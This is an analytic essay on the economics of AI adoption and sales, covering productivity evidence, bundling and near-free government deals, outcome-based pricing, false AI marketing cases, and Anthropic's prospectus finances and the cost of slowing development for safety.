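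Staff cuts have also fallen short of managers' expectations. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32 per cent of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce within a year. In 2026, 14 per cent said it had done so, but 39 per cent expected it to do so in the next year. Budgets have not fallen, even though the savings in wages have taken longer than expected.

### Why firms keep buying

Firms may be paying for AI early to learn how to use it. Economists describe a productivity J-curve, in which a new technology brings little measurable gain while firms train people and reorganise, then larger gains later. Humlum and Vestergaard think Danish workplaces could be in the early part of that curve. At the company with the target, the gain was about 51 per cent three months after a developer adopted AI and 99 per cent after nine months. This suggests that a firm that waited a year to adopt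 AI would have a year's less experience with it than rivals that had not waited.

But the tools were improving over the same months, and He and colleagues could not separate the effect of practice from that of better models. Demirer and colleagues tried to do so by following people who had adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its release. These users' gain leveled off while Opus 4 and 4.1 were Anthropic's best models, then rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out. The gain for autocomplete users, whose model did not change during the period, did not grow.

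If most of the improvement comes from the model, a firm loses less by waiting than it fears, because it can buy the better version when it does start. But the result also supports the argument about commercial pressure, since it is some of the best evidence that customers get more out of each new model and so have a reason to pay for the next one. Demirer and colleagues also cite a finding that users of the Cursor code editor sent its agents 44 per cent more messages per week after new models appeared in late 2025.

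Firms may instead buy because others are buying, or because sellers have persuaded them. Among Danish employers in the same line of work, size, age, productivity and other recorded traits explained only 1.3 per cent of the differences in who encouraged chatbot use. If firms were buying according to need, one might expect similar firms to make similar choices more often. TechInformed, a trade publication, reports that the US Bureau of Economic Analysis found that early adopters' reasons for using AI did not consistently match what later happened in their industries. That looks as if firms were following fashion, although sensible people are often wrong about what an unfamiliar tool will be good for.

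In McKinsey's survey, a fifth of respondents said operating costs had limited their organisation's use of AI. The most successful organisations reported such limits on coding agents about three times as often as the others, perhaps because they use the agents heavily. Michael Chui, who co-wrote the survey, says companies increasingly treat chatbots as a necessary cost of doing business, like email. Companies don't ask each year what return they get on email, and they wouldn't easily cancel it.

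Coding agents are expensive enough that managers consider the cost, so learning is the more plausible explanation for spending on them. Habit and imitation probably explain more of the spending on general chatbots. Modest returns can justify both, since the tools cost little compared with employing the people who use them.

Renewals would be better evidence than first purchases of whether firms are learning from AI or following fashion. A firm that is learning should drop the uses that failed and spend more on those that worked, while one following fashion would renew whatever its competitors renewed. McKinsey could check whether, among the 552 people who took part in both of its last two surveys, those who saw no effect on earnings in 2025 had raised their budgets by 2026. The Danish records could show whether adopters became more profitable once company accounts for the years after 2022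 are available. A large company could also give the same model to some departments, chosen at random, a year later than to others. If the later departments caught up within weeks, paying early to learn would have had little benefit.

### Slow adoption and fast spending

Narayanan and Kapoor forecast that large economic effects will take decades, partly because organisations change slowly. However capable a model is, a firm still has to find a use for it, change its own procedures and decide who is responsible for the model's mistakes. Tinkoff and colleagues similarly say that the limiting factor is increasingly "the organization's ability to absorb change".

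The Census figures and the small gains in old code fit this argument. The evidence from software companies fits it less well. At the company with the target, the share of pull requests written by AI rose from almost none to about 90 per cent in roughly a year. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that this was an unusually willing firm in the industry where adoption is easiest, and that even there the review process had trouble keeping up.

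Their argument concerns slower adoption, which doesn't necessarily mean slow growth in sales, because the Census counts firms, not how much each one spends. Between July 2025 and April 2026, the company with the target increased its spending per developer on Claude Code about twentyfold, but it would have counted as one user throughout. AI developers can earn a great deal from a minority of firms like this while most firms buy nothing.

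## How AI tools are sold, and what that does to buyers' decisions

A seller can make a firm more likely to deploy an AI tool without improving the tool, for example by delaying the bill or building the tool into software the firm already pays for. If such methods explain most sales, the demand behind AI development is weaker than revenue suggests. But if workers and managers would have sought out the tools anyway, demand would continue even if every seller stopped using these methods.

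### Free tiers and advocates at work

Anthropic, like its main rivals, offers a free basic version of its chatbot, Claude. In the prospectus for its share listing, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company calls individual users a "powerful top-of-funnel engine", as The New Republic reports. In sales, the funnel is the narrowing path from the many people who try a product to the few who pay well for it. Anthropic tells investors that people who find Claude useful promote it at work, and that adoption then spreads to their teams and eventually to whole organisations. Dropbox, Slack and Zoom pitched their own free versions to investors in the same way.

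By the time an employer considers buying an AI tool, some of its staff may already rely on it through private accounts, so refusing to buy no longer means that the organisation goes without AI. In a Thomson Reuters study cited in FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending*, 27 per cent of government professionals said they used AI tools their organisation had not approved. A manager who worries about confidential documents then has to choose between paying for a version she can supervise and policing her staff's use of private accounts.

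The advocates are sincere, but they mostly know how the tool feels to use. The programmers in METR's 2025 trial would have recommended AI while it was slowing them down. Advocates may also not notice the extra checking their faster work creates for colleagues. But a free tier lets an employer learn something about the tool before spending money, and people won't advocate for a tool they dislike. This practice depends more on real demand than the others do.

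### Adding AI to software people already pay for

In October 2024, Microsoft added its AI assistant, Copilot, to the Australian home versions of Microsoft 365, the subscription that includes Word and Excel. The yearly price rose from A$109 to A$159 for the Personal plan and from A$139 to A$179 for the Family plan. A year later, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) took the company to court. In *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians*, the ACCC alleges that Microsoft led about 2.7 million customers to believe they had to accept Copilot at the higher price or cancel. Microsoft also offered a "Classic" plan without Copilot at the old price, but customers saw this option only after they had begun to cancel.

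If all those customers had renewed at the new prices, they would have paid between A$108 million and A$135 million more each year. Customers who wanted Word but not Copilot would have paid the increase just by letting their subscriptions renew.

Microsoft apologized within days of the lawsuit and offered refunds, according to Maruccia's *Microsoft apologizes for upselling Copilot bundles, offers refunds to millions of users*, but it is contesting the case. *Necessary Innovation or Hidden Choices?*, an article published on 20 July 2026 by the Australian law firm Maddocks, describes Microsoft's defence. Microsoft admits that the emails did not mention the Classic plan, but argues that subscribers pay for software that keeps changing, and that Classic was a temporary offer meant to retain people who were leaving. Maddocks thinks the court will be hard to persuade. The case was awaiting judgment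 when the article appeared.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened an investigation a week later into how Microsoft had presented the same change to British customers, who moved automatically to a plan that cost £25 a year more than Classic. CMA's *Microsoft* (2026) states that the regulator has made no finding and that Italy's competition authority is also investigating.

Sellers bundle AI into business subscriptions as well as home ones. In January 2025, Google stopped selling its Gemini assistant to businesses as a $20 monthly extra and included it in its office software instead, raising the price of a standard plan from $12 to $14 per user. Two dollars from every user brings in as much as $20 from one user in ten, so Google earned more by bundling if fewer than a tenth would have bought the extra. In Britain, the CMA is separately examining Microsoft's position in business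 software and must decide by February 2027 whether to subject the company to special rules.

A manager has to justify buying a separate AI product, but when AI is bundled with the company's email, she would have to justify switching email programs to avoid paying for it. Few firms would switch over a $2 price increase, so bundled sales are weak evidence that customers value AI. Bundling may still be a good deal for buyers who wanted Gemini, since they now pay much less for it.

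### Nearly free for the US government

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for US federal agencies, began offering them AI at nominal prices in 2025 through its OneGov programme. GSA (2025) announced ChatGPT Enterprise at $1 per agency in August. A week later, GSA added Claude, also for $1. Google offered Gemini for 47 cents. By May 2026, agencies had placed more than 120 orders, which made AI available to about 3.4 million people.

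Laura Stanton, the acting head of the GSA division that runs the programme, said agencies wanted to try new technologies before committing to a lengthy purchase. At $1, an agency can deploy a tool before working out whether it is worth the full price. It faces that question when the offer ends, by which time its staff have organised their work around the tool.

Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in government procurement at George Washington University, thinks such habits are the real drawback of the offers. She said in a webinar that she would weep if she had to destroy her own Claude account, which holds her projects. FedScoop also quotes her as predicting that the bargaining power agencies had during the trial period "will not survive renewal".

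The first renewals only partly support her claim. From October 2026, OpenAI charges agencies for what they use, at half its usual price and with no minimum, for 27 months. It also waived a fee of $15 per user per month (FedScoop, *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*). Anthropic also switched to charging by use, at a 40 per cent discount (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). But Google kept Gemini at 47 cents and extended the offer to 28 February 2027 (Will, 2026, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*). An agency can stop using ChatGPT or Claude without owing a minimum payment, and it can get Gemini for almost nothing.

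But a buyer can tell little about the eventual bill from a percentage discount. If an agency's 10,000 employees each used $10 worth of ChatGPT a month at the normal price, the agency would pay $600,000 a year after the discount, compared with $1 under the original offer.

GSA credits the AI agreements with saving about $1.4 billion, or $400 for each of the roughly 3.5 million employees with access. That would be a real saving only if agencies would otherwise have bought as much AI at the regular price, and many would probably have bought it for far fewer people.

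### Charging for the work instead of the user

Sellers of business software have traditionally charged per user. a16z's *AI is driving a shift towards outcome-based pricing* (2024), a newsletter from a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, gives the example of Zendesk, whose customer-support software costs $115 a month for each support agent. If Zendesk's AI resolves requests by itself, the companies that use it need fewer support agents and pay for fewer users. The firm expects sellers to respond with outcome-based pricing, charging for each completed task. Intercom's *Fin pricing* lists a charge of $0.99 for each request its AI agent, Fin, resolves.

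Suppose a company has 100 support agents who each cost $3,600 and resolve 600 requests a month, so the average request costs $6 in wages. The table shows monthly figures if AI takes over some requests and the company reduces its staff to match. The last two columns show what a seller would earn under each pricing method.

| Share of requests AI resolves | Agents needed | Wages | Seller's income at $115 per user | Seller's income at $0.99 per resolution |
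|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | $360,000 | $11,500 | $0 |
| 30% | 70 | $252,000 | $8,050 | $17,820 |
| 68% | 32 | $115,200 | $3,680 | $40,392 |

If the seller charges per user, it loses $115 a month for every job its AI replaces, but charging per resolution earns it $594, the fee for the 600 requests that one human agent would have handled. Charging per resolution also lets the seller compete for a much larger budget, since the company spends over thirty times as much on agents as on their software. The a16z newsletter makes the same pitch when it says that "Software is becoming labor".

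The share in the last row comes from a real customer, the personal-finance app Rocket Money, but the wages and staff numbers are invented. Built In's *In an AI-Driven Economy, What Are Customers Actually Paying For?*, which takes the seller's side, reports that Rocket Money handles more than 60,000 support conversations a month and that Fin resolves 68 per cent of them.

Outcome-based pricing makes it easier for a buyer to start, because the buyer pays nothing if the tool resolves no requests. Sierra, another seller of AI support agents, also charges nothing if a person has to take over the task, according to Salesforce Ben, a website about Salesforce's products. But the buyer's wage bill falls only if it cuts staff or leaves vacancies unfilled. If the company in the example kept all 100 human agents, the AI would add about $40,000 a month to its costs, and its finance director would see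 the charge grow with each request those agents no longer handled. A small flat fee would put less pressure on the company to reduce its staff.

Fin counts a conversation as resolved if the customer leaves without asking for more help, even if the customer has given up. If a tenth of the 40,800 requests in the last row came back to a human agent, handling them would cost $24,480 in wages. The company would still save over five times its Fin bill, so it would have little financial reason to dispute how Fin counts resolutions. Intercom also charges $0.99 when Fin completes a procedure that the buyer has designed to end with a handover to a person.

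The price per resolution has stayed at $0.99 since Fin's launch in 2023, although AI has become much cheaper. Between late 2022 and late 2024, the price of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens (the word fragments that models process), according to Stanford University's AI Index for 2025. Newer versions of Fin presumably do more for each request. Even so, sellers who compare their price with a $6 human reply can keep some of the savings from cheaper computing, at least until a competitor undercuts them. If the seller gets its model from another company, only part of the 99 cents reaches a frontier developer.

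Outcome-based bills are hard to predict because a product launch can bring a surge of requests. Intercom now lets customers buy a year's supply of resolutions in advance, which makes spending more predictable but brings back the commitment that outcome-based pricing was supposed to remove. Other sellers are still experimenting with how to charge. Salesforce first charged for each conversation with its AI agents, then introduced credits, and more recently began charging per resolution for one of the agents.

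Under their new government contracts, the developers charge by the token instead. Wilkinson writes that charging by use has rapidly replaced charging per user in private companies as well. The seller then earns more when a model uses more tokens to reach an answer, and gets paid even if the answer is wrong. The research firm Gartner warns that customers struggle to predict these costs, partly because sellers don't explain clearly how they count and bill tokens. Tracy Woo, an analyst at Forrester, points out that a few heavy users can account for much of the bill, so successful adoption becomes "a budgeting challenge".

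### Vendor engineers and usage targets

A firm may like a tool but never get it working with its own records and procedures, so some developers send engineers to set it up. When xAI offered its Grok models to federal agencies for 42 cents until March 2027, it also promised dedicated engineers to help agencies use them, according to GSA (2025).

In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, the cost of fitting a tool into the work, k, keeps firms from automating everything. If a vendor's engineers reduced k from 1 to 0.7 in the five-firm example, each firm would automate 90 per cent of its tasks instead of 63. The engineers may also make the customer more dependent on the vendor, because they know how the new system works and the customer's staff may not. But they can find out sooner than an office manager could whether the tool is suitable.

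Employers also push their staff to use AI. In April 2025, Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the online-shopping company Shopify, told employees that he expected everyone to use it. Performance reviews would cover how well they used it, and teams that wanted to hire would first have to explain why AI could not do the work. The hiring rule reverses the usual burden of proof, because managers normally have to justify buying software rather than hiring a person.

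When a developer charges by use, a customer's target for how much its employees use AI works much like a sales target for the developer. At the software company that told its engineers to double their output, spending on Claude Code rose about twentyfold in nine months. Some of that increase probably came from better tools. But employees who must show that they use AI, and don't pay for it themselves, will also use it where it helps very little.

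### False and inflated claims

US regulators have taken action against some sellers for overstating what their AI can do. In 2024, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer", had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000. The following year, the FTC sued Air AI, which sold small businesses a system that it said could replace their sales and support staff. The FTC alleged that some customers had lost as much as $250,000.

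The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which protects investors, has brought similar cases. Presto Automation sold restaurants a system for taking drive-through orders and said the system had removed the need for people to take them. The SEC found in January 2025 that most orders had needed human help. It imposed no fine, partly because of Presto's poor finances.

The SEC and federal prosecutors also charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with telling investors that AI completed the app's purchases when workers in the Philippines were doing much of the work by hand. The company had raised more than $40 million. Because the alleged falsehood was told to investors, it could draw money into AI even if the app saved customers no time.

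False claims hurt small buyers most, because large companies can test a tool before signing a contract. There are too few cases, and most of the sellers involved are too small, to show that AI sales generally depend on deception. True numbers that lead buyers to expect too much are probably a more common problem.

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that an assistant built with OpenAI's technology had handled 2.3 million customer conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the total. Klarna said the assistant did the work of 700 full-time agents and estimated that it would improve that year's profit by $40 million. Klarna was a buyer, but with the announcement it also advertised its supplier's product and presented itself to investors as a modern company, not long before it listed its shares.

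To handle all the chatbot's conversations, 700 agents working 160 hours a month would each have had to handle one every three minutes, yet Klarna said customers had previously waited 11 minutes for a solution. These figures could both be true, because agents often handle several chats at once and some customers may ask a chatbot things they wouldn't ask a person. The "700 agents" figure was an estimate of equivalent work, not a count of jobs lost.

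In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, acknowledged that the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. It began hiring again so that customers could always speak to a person. Klarna kept its AI assistant, though many news reports treated the change as a failure of the technology, and by November the company claimed the assistant did the work of 853 human agents. Klarna had misjudged how many people it still needed. Other firms that copied its first announcement would have made the same mistake, and might not have had the money to correct it.

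### Selling scribes on billing

Sellers of AI scribes promise doctors less typing and hospital finance departments more revenue. US insurers pay more for a visit when the notes show it was complicated, and some pay more for patients with more recorded illnesses. In 2025, Ambience Healthcare, which sells a scribe, announced a model that it said was 27 per cent better than doctors at choosing diagnosis codes.

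Suppose a doctor has 3,000 patient visits a year and uses an AI scribe that costs $3,000. If fuller notes justify billing an extra $40 for one visit in twenty, the hospital collects $6,000, twice the scribe's cost, even if the doctor saves no time. A finance director might therefore buy the scribe for extra revenue that matters little to the doctor who asked for it.

More accurate codes, like those in the Wisconsin trial, bring in legitimate income for work the hospital has already done, but an insurer or the government has to pay it. If every hospital bought a scribe and insurers responded by cutting their rates, hospitals might need scribes just to restore their previous income. They would then keep spending money on scribes even if the scribes saved no labour.

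### How buyers resist, and how much is push

Sellers have less control over large customers than these practices suggest. In Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones*, several business leaders say their technology departments avoid long commitments to one model so that they can switch when a better one appears. Executives at Wall Street banks say they want to offer their staff several models. The article also mentions a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had missed its own targets for revenue and users.

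Microsoft, which has perhaps the strongest sales force in business software, may also have had trouble selling AI. In December 2025 the technology news site The Information reported that some of its divisions had lowered growth targets for AI products after many salespeople missed them. Microsoft denied lowering its overall sales quotas for AI and said the report had confused growth targets with quotas. Even if the report was right, Microsoft could still have been selling more AI than the year before.

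User demand is strongest for coding tools. Programmers turned down paid work to avoid doing without them, and many employers pay by use, so their spending falls if people use the tools less. User demand also explains most private use of chatbots, since civil servants who open unapproved accounts do so by choice. Sellers' efforts matter more for office assistants. Bundles and $1 offers gave millions of people assistants they hadn't asked for, and some then found them useful. Sales methods probably have more effect on how soon an organisation deploys AI, and to how many of its staff, than on whether it ever does.

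Two of the cases could help measure the difference. Microsoft wrote to about 3 million Australian subscribers about the cheaper plan, so the proportion who gave up Copilot would show how many had been paying for it only by default. Government agencies that take up OpenAI's new offer pay for each use of ChatGPT. If they spend little over the next year, presumably most of the more than 1 million government employees who already had access had no great need for it.

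If sellers stopped pressuring buyers, developers would lose some revenue, but probably not the customers who spend the most per person. Those customers also put the most pressure on developers to keep improving their models, because they compare products and can switch quickly. Being able to switch protects them from overselling, but it also makes it riskier for one developer to stop improving its models while others continue. A developer could slow down for longer before losing an agency whose staff find moving their projects too daunting.

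## What company accounts show about the cost of slowing down

Easy switching is dangerous for a developer mainly because its bills don't shrink when customers leave. Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and amended it a week later with third-quarter results, so outsiders can compare the income it might lose with the bills that would remain. OpenAI has also filed for a share listing, but confidentially, so outsiders can't yet make the same comparison for it.

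### Income that can leave and costs that stay

Anthropic's revenue rose 47 per cent, from $11.56 billion in the second quarter to $16.96 billion in the third, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. Customers who were already buying from it a year earlier were spending about nine times as much. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* notes that many large customers have no long-term contract, so they can cut their spending at any time. Five customers provided about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of the year, Financial Express reports.

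Computing and infrastructure cost Anthropic about $10 billion in the third quarter. Much of this is fixed, because the company rents chips and data centres years in advance and pays for them whether or not customers use them. It also rents some capacity for short periods at a much higher price. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* reports that $5 billion of this short-term capacity was a main reason for the quarter's operating loss, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. Long contracts therefore save a developer money, but each one makes it more expensive to slow down later.

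Anthropic is much further from running out of money than its $104 billion net loss for the first nine months suggests. About $94 billion of the loss came from a rise in the value of notes that investors could convert into shares, which used no cash. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that, before the listing, the company still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised.

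Income also depends on a steady supply of new models. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that more than 80 per cent of the latest quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old. That figure is better treated as a worst case for the share of revenue that would be lost if releases stopped than as an estimate of it. Similarly, a carmaker that updates its cars every spring sells mostly this year's version, but most of its buyers would take last year's if there were no update.

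Anthropic's third quarter was a mild test of what happens when a developer falls behind. Mowshowitz thinks its models had become less attractive in practice, because users disliked several versions of Opus and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive. Revenue growth fell from 145 per cent in the second quarter to 47 per cent in the third, but revenue still rose by $5.4 billion. Customers seem to tolerate a weaker product for a few months, at least while the whole market is growing this fast. But Anthropic kept releasing models throughout, so the quarter is a poor guide to the effect of a complete halt.

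A halt would also give cheaper products time to catch up. Yeni Şafak cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that freely downloadable models trail the best closed ones by about four months. If Anthropic released nothing for six months and these open models kept improving at the same pace, they would match its best model after about four months. Their progress might slow, though, because some of their developers train on the outputs of other models and would have less to learn from.

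Open models have already taken over much of the routine work. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, they handled more than half of the text in August, up from 13 per cent in April, yet Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the money spent there. Many customers evidently pay extra for quality. A developer that let its advantage in quality disappear would probably have to charge much less. Prices are falling anyway. Anthropic cut the price of Opus by 20 per cent in September, after OpenAI cut its prices fivefold in July.

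### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Reported totals for Anthropic's compute commitments, its contracts to pay for computing in future years, range from $417 billion to $895 billion. They differ mainly because some include contracts the company could still cancel.

| Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|
| At least $417 billion | Rent for chips and servers, agreed since late 2025, that Anthropic owes whatever happens to its business |
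| Nearly twice as much | The same, plus contracts that it can cancel or has only planned |
| $895.4 billion | All purchase commitments and leases at 30 September, from the November amendment |
| $70 billion | The part of the $895.4 billion due within 12 months |

The first two amounts come from Yeni Şafak and the last from Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*. The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?* gives a total of more than $500 billion, based on the prospectus Reuters had seen. Mowshowitz's figure of roughly $800 billion fits the second row. The November total may be higher because Anthropic had signed more contracts or finalized some planned ones. It is safest to treat $417 billion as firm and the remaining $478 billion or so as uncertain.

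A cancellable contract can commit a company to much less than its headline value. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) describes an agreement for Anthropic to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. Either side can end it with 90 days' notice, so if Anthropic gave notice, it would owe about $3.75 billion more for that period.

The commitments run until 2045, but $70 billion is due in the first year. Four quarters at the third-quarter rate would bring in $67.8 billion, and Anthropic also has to pay its staff. It tells investors that it must expand revenue rapidly to meet its commitments. A company in this position can't stop growing, even if it keeps its current customers, unless it is willing to draw down its cash.

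### An illustration: two quarters without a new model

As an illustration, suppose Anthropic releases no new models for two quarters while its rivals continue. Its revenue starts at $17 billion a quarter. Its computing payments are $17.5 billion a quarter, one-fourth of the $70 billion due within a year. Its other costs stay at $7.5 billion a quarter, equal to its third-quarter operating costs excluding computing.

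In the milder case, Anthropic loses revenue equal to what its five largest customers pay, or 25 per cent of the total. In the severe case, it loses the 80 per cent of revenue that came from recent models. Half of each loss occurs in the first quarter and half in the second. The table also includes a case with no losses. All amounts are in billions of dollars.

| | No customers leave | A quarter of revenue goes | 80 per cent of revenue goes |
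|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, first quarter | 17.0 | 14.9 | 10.2 |
| Revenue, second quarter | 17.0 | 12.8 | 3.4 |
| Payments, both quarters | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Shortfall | 16.0 | 22.4 | 36.4 |
| Cash left out of $131 billion | 115.0 | 108.6 | 94.6 |

Anthropic could pay its bills in all three cases, even without the money from its listing. The listing and a private sale of shares brought in about $107 billion more. If Anthropic kept all of that, the severe case would use about 15 per cent of its cash. With revenue still at $3.4 billion a quarter and payments unchanged, the rest would last only a little over two years. In the milder case it would last more than four.

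The illustration overstates the cost of stopping training in one respect, because a developer could use its chips to serve customers instead, or let its expensive short-term contracts lapse. But it also leaves out the loss of the growth that investors were paying for. Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*, a Swedish article based on Reuters' reporting, says the hoped-for valuation of over $2 trillion rested on a forecast of $190 billion to $200 billion in revenue in 2028.

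To reach the middle of that range from $17 billion a quarter, Anthropic would have to grow by about 15 per cent every quarter. If revenue first stayed flat for two quarters, it would have to grow by 21 per cent a quarter afterwards, or by 28 per cent if it had also lost 25 per cent of its revenue. Anthropic grew faster than this even in a disappointing third quarter, but few companies sustain such rates for years. The research firm PitchBook (2026) calculated that even the company's earlier valuation of $965 billion required $345 billion to $450 billion in revenue in 2030.

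A six-month delay would therefore threaten Anthropic's share price long before it threatened the company's survival. Anthropic later announced a training delay of at least six weeks, which is much shorter than the six months in this example.

### What Anthropic tells investors about safety and pace

Anthropic warns that it could fall behind competitors "that do not adopt similar constraints", so the warning covers only the risk of acting alone. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports that the company also tells investors it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new releases to stay competitive, because releases drive use and revenue.

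Safety research competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled researchers. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that Anthropic calls the work "resource-intensive" and its financial returns unclear. The prospectus contains no figure for safety spending, but the company said separately that safety took about 6 per cent of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July. If that week was typical, doubling the share would leave 88 per cent for other research, so Anthropic could do considerably more safety research without slowing development much. Shortages of skilled researchers might matter more.

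Companies have legal reasons to list every risk they can think of. John Coffee, a securities-law expert at Columbia Law School, says in Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* that such disclosures limit a company's liability for securities fraud once the regulator has approved them. A warning that safety could reduce sales is therefore poor evidence of how much they would fall. Anthropic's descriptions of its actual business are more informative, because investors can sue if they are false.

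Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as committing Anthropic to only one step on slowing down that it would take alone, which is letting outside evaluators work inside the company. On this reading, everything else has to apply across the industry. Anthropic had taken the same position in a June paper. Wealth Professional's *Why would an AI company headed for an IPO* reports that the company was prepared to slow or pause if other leading developers and governments accepted the same conditions and outsiders could verify it.

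Ten days after Amodei called for a slower pace, Anthropic released Opus 5.5. The company explained that he meant future models that could fully automate AI research, not the models it was already selling. The release is consistent with that position, and Anthropic would lose less revenue from a slowdown in the short run because it could keep selling its current products. But according to Mowshowitz, the core of Anthropic's business plan is to have AI build better AI, and the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. If so, a slowdown would apply to the models Anthropic expects its future to depend on.

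Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September. The company acknowledges in its prospectus that this approach could make its models advance faster than its safety measures, according to the Arizona Daily Star's *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, David Hsu, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, objects that the company is asking investors to fund a race while admitting that safety may not keep up.

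If an AI company didn't slow down and caused a catastrophe, its investors would bear only part of the damage. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic warns a catastrophe caused by AI could be too costly for any single insurer, and perhaps for the whole insurance industry. Shareholders can lose no more than they invested. Any further harm is an externality, so they have less reason than the public to accept lower growth for greater safety.

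### How investors reacted to talk of slowing down

Amodei published his call on Saturday 12 September, and Altman and Musk said they agreed. On Monday, AI-linked shares fell around the world. The Straits Times' *Global AI stocks tumble as industry's biggest names sound the alarm* reports that an index of American chip companies dropped 6 per cent, and that SoftBank, an investor in OpenAI, fell by as much as 13.2 per cent. Some losses shrank by the end of the day. The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026) reports that Nvidia closed down 3.3 per cent, its competitor AMD 4 per cent, and a fund that tracks the Nasdaq only 0.5 per cent.

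Slowdown fears weren't the only possible cause, since investors were also expecting the US Federal Reserve to raise interest rates that week, according to Mint's *US market crash*. But the pattern of the losses fits a fear of slower spending on equipment. Lam Research and Applied Materials, which make chipmaking machines, fell by 8 and 7 per cent during the day, compared with a little over 1.4 per cent for Meta and Amazon. Ipek Ozkardeskaya, an analyst at the bank Swissquote, asked who would pay for the infrastructure if AI slowed, since the leases and debts would remain.

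Investors were reacting to the possibility that all developers would slow together, which would reduce demand for chips, so these falls don't measure what it would cost one developer to pause alone. If only Anthropic paused, its customers might move to OpenAI, and Nvidia could sell about as many chips as before. Neither developer had listed its shares yet, so neither had a share price that could show what the call had cost it.

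By late October, some investors had lowered their valuation of Anthropic from $2 trillion to about $1.5 trillion. The Arizona Daily Star reports that they did so after the company disclosed some of its finances at an investor event, so the call for a slowdown was probably not the main reason. On 19 November the company sold 980 million shares at $83, above its initial range of $70 to $78. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that the shares closed at just over $97 on a day when major US share indexes fell to seven-month lows.

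The record listing shows that a chief executive can ask his industry to slow down and still raise a great deal of money two months later, but investors might have paid less if they had expected him to get his way. Some of the buyers had other reasons to buy. According to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut*, funds that track share indexes may buy up to 30 per cent of the shares on offer by the end of the year, whatever their managers think of the company. Nvidia, Google, Broadcom and other technology companies bought $26 billion of shares privately. Some of them sell chips or computing power, so part of their money may come back to them as sales.

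OpenAI chose not to list in 2026. Altman told Fortune that "Given everything happening with safety", it was an ill-advised moment to go public. But Hindustan Times notes that OpenAI had already indicated that it was unlikely to be ready before 2027, so it may not have given up money for the sake of caution. It now plans to list in 2027. Waiting also lets it see how investors treat Anthropic first.

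### Who could decide to slow Anthropic down

The directors of an ordinary company might worry that shareholders would replace them if they gave up profits for safety. Anthropic's directors have more protection because the company is a public benefit corporation. Delaware law requires directors of such companies to balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people affected by the company's conduct and against its stated public purpose. Anthropic's stated purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The directors could use this to justify an expensive delay, but the law would also let them stay at the frontier if they decided that served humanity better.

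The Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors. Its trustees are supposed to be independent experts without a financial interest in the company. The seven founders own only about 10 per cent of the company, but a special share gives them jointly 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Public shareholders can vote on these matters too, but they can't win if the founders stay united. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) goes further and complains that they will have "zero voice" in how Anthropic is run.

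The Trust may be less powerful than it looks. Mowshowitz finds that the founders and employees together can overrule it, and he thinks it serves good corporate governance, with no particular focus on AI safety. He expects the founders to run the company as long as enough of them stay. Whether Anthropic slows down is therefore largely up to the seven founders, whose shares were worth nearly $150 billion at the listing price. A 20 per cent fall would cost them about $30 billion. Some of them might accept that loss more readily than an employee who was counting on her shares to buy a house.

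The structure protects the founders' decisions from outside investors, whether those investors want a slower pace or a faster one.

Control over votes also doesn't give directors control over contracts or customers. If they stopped releasing models, at least $417 billion in rent would still be due, and customers could still leave. Lenders have no vote, but they can charge more or refuse to lend. Amodei told CNBC that he would like Anthropic to borrow at some point and hopes it will earn an investment-grade credit rating, which agencies give to reliable borrowers. A company with that aim has to consider how lenders would view a long halt.

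### Whether a shortage of money would slow AI more

In *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* (2025), Kshirsagar and Chen argue that AI companies may never earn enough to pay for what they are building. The consultancy Bain & Company estimates that by 2030, AI firms will earn about $800 billion a year less than they need. Kshirsagar and Chen raise this estimate to more than $1.5 trillion because they think AI chips last one to three years, while companies usually spread their cost over five or six years in their accounts.

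Kshirsagar and Chen give the example of a firm that invests $100 billion, half of it in chips. The chips cost $8.3 billion a year if they last six years, but $16.7 billion a year if they last three. A firm that assumes six years when its chips last only three overstates its profit by $8.3 billion a year. Kshirsagar and Chen call this a "capital subsidy" because it helps the firm raise money and offer customers low prices.

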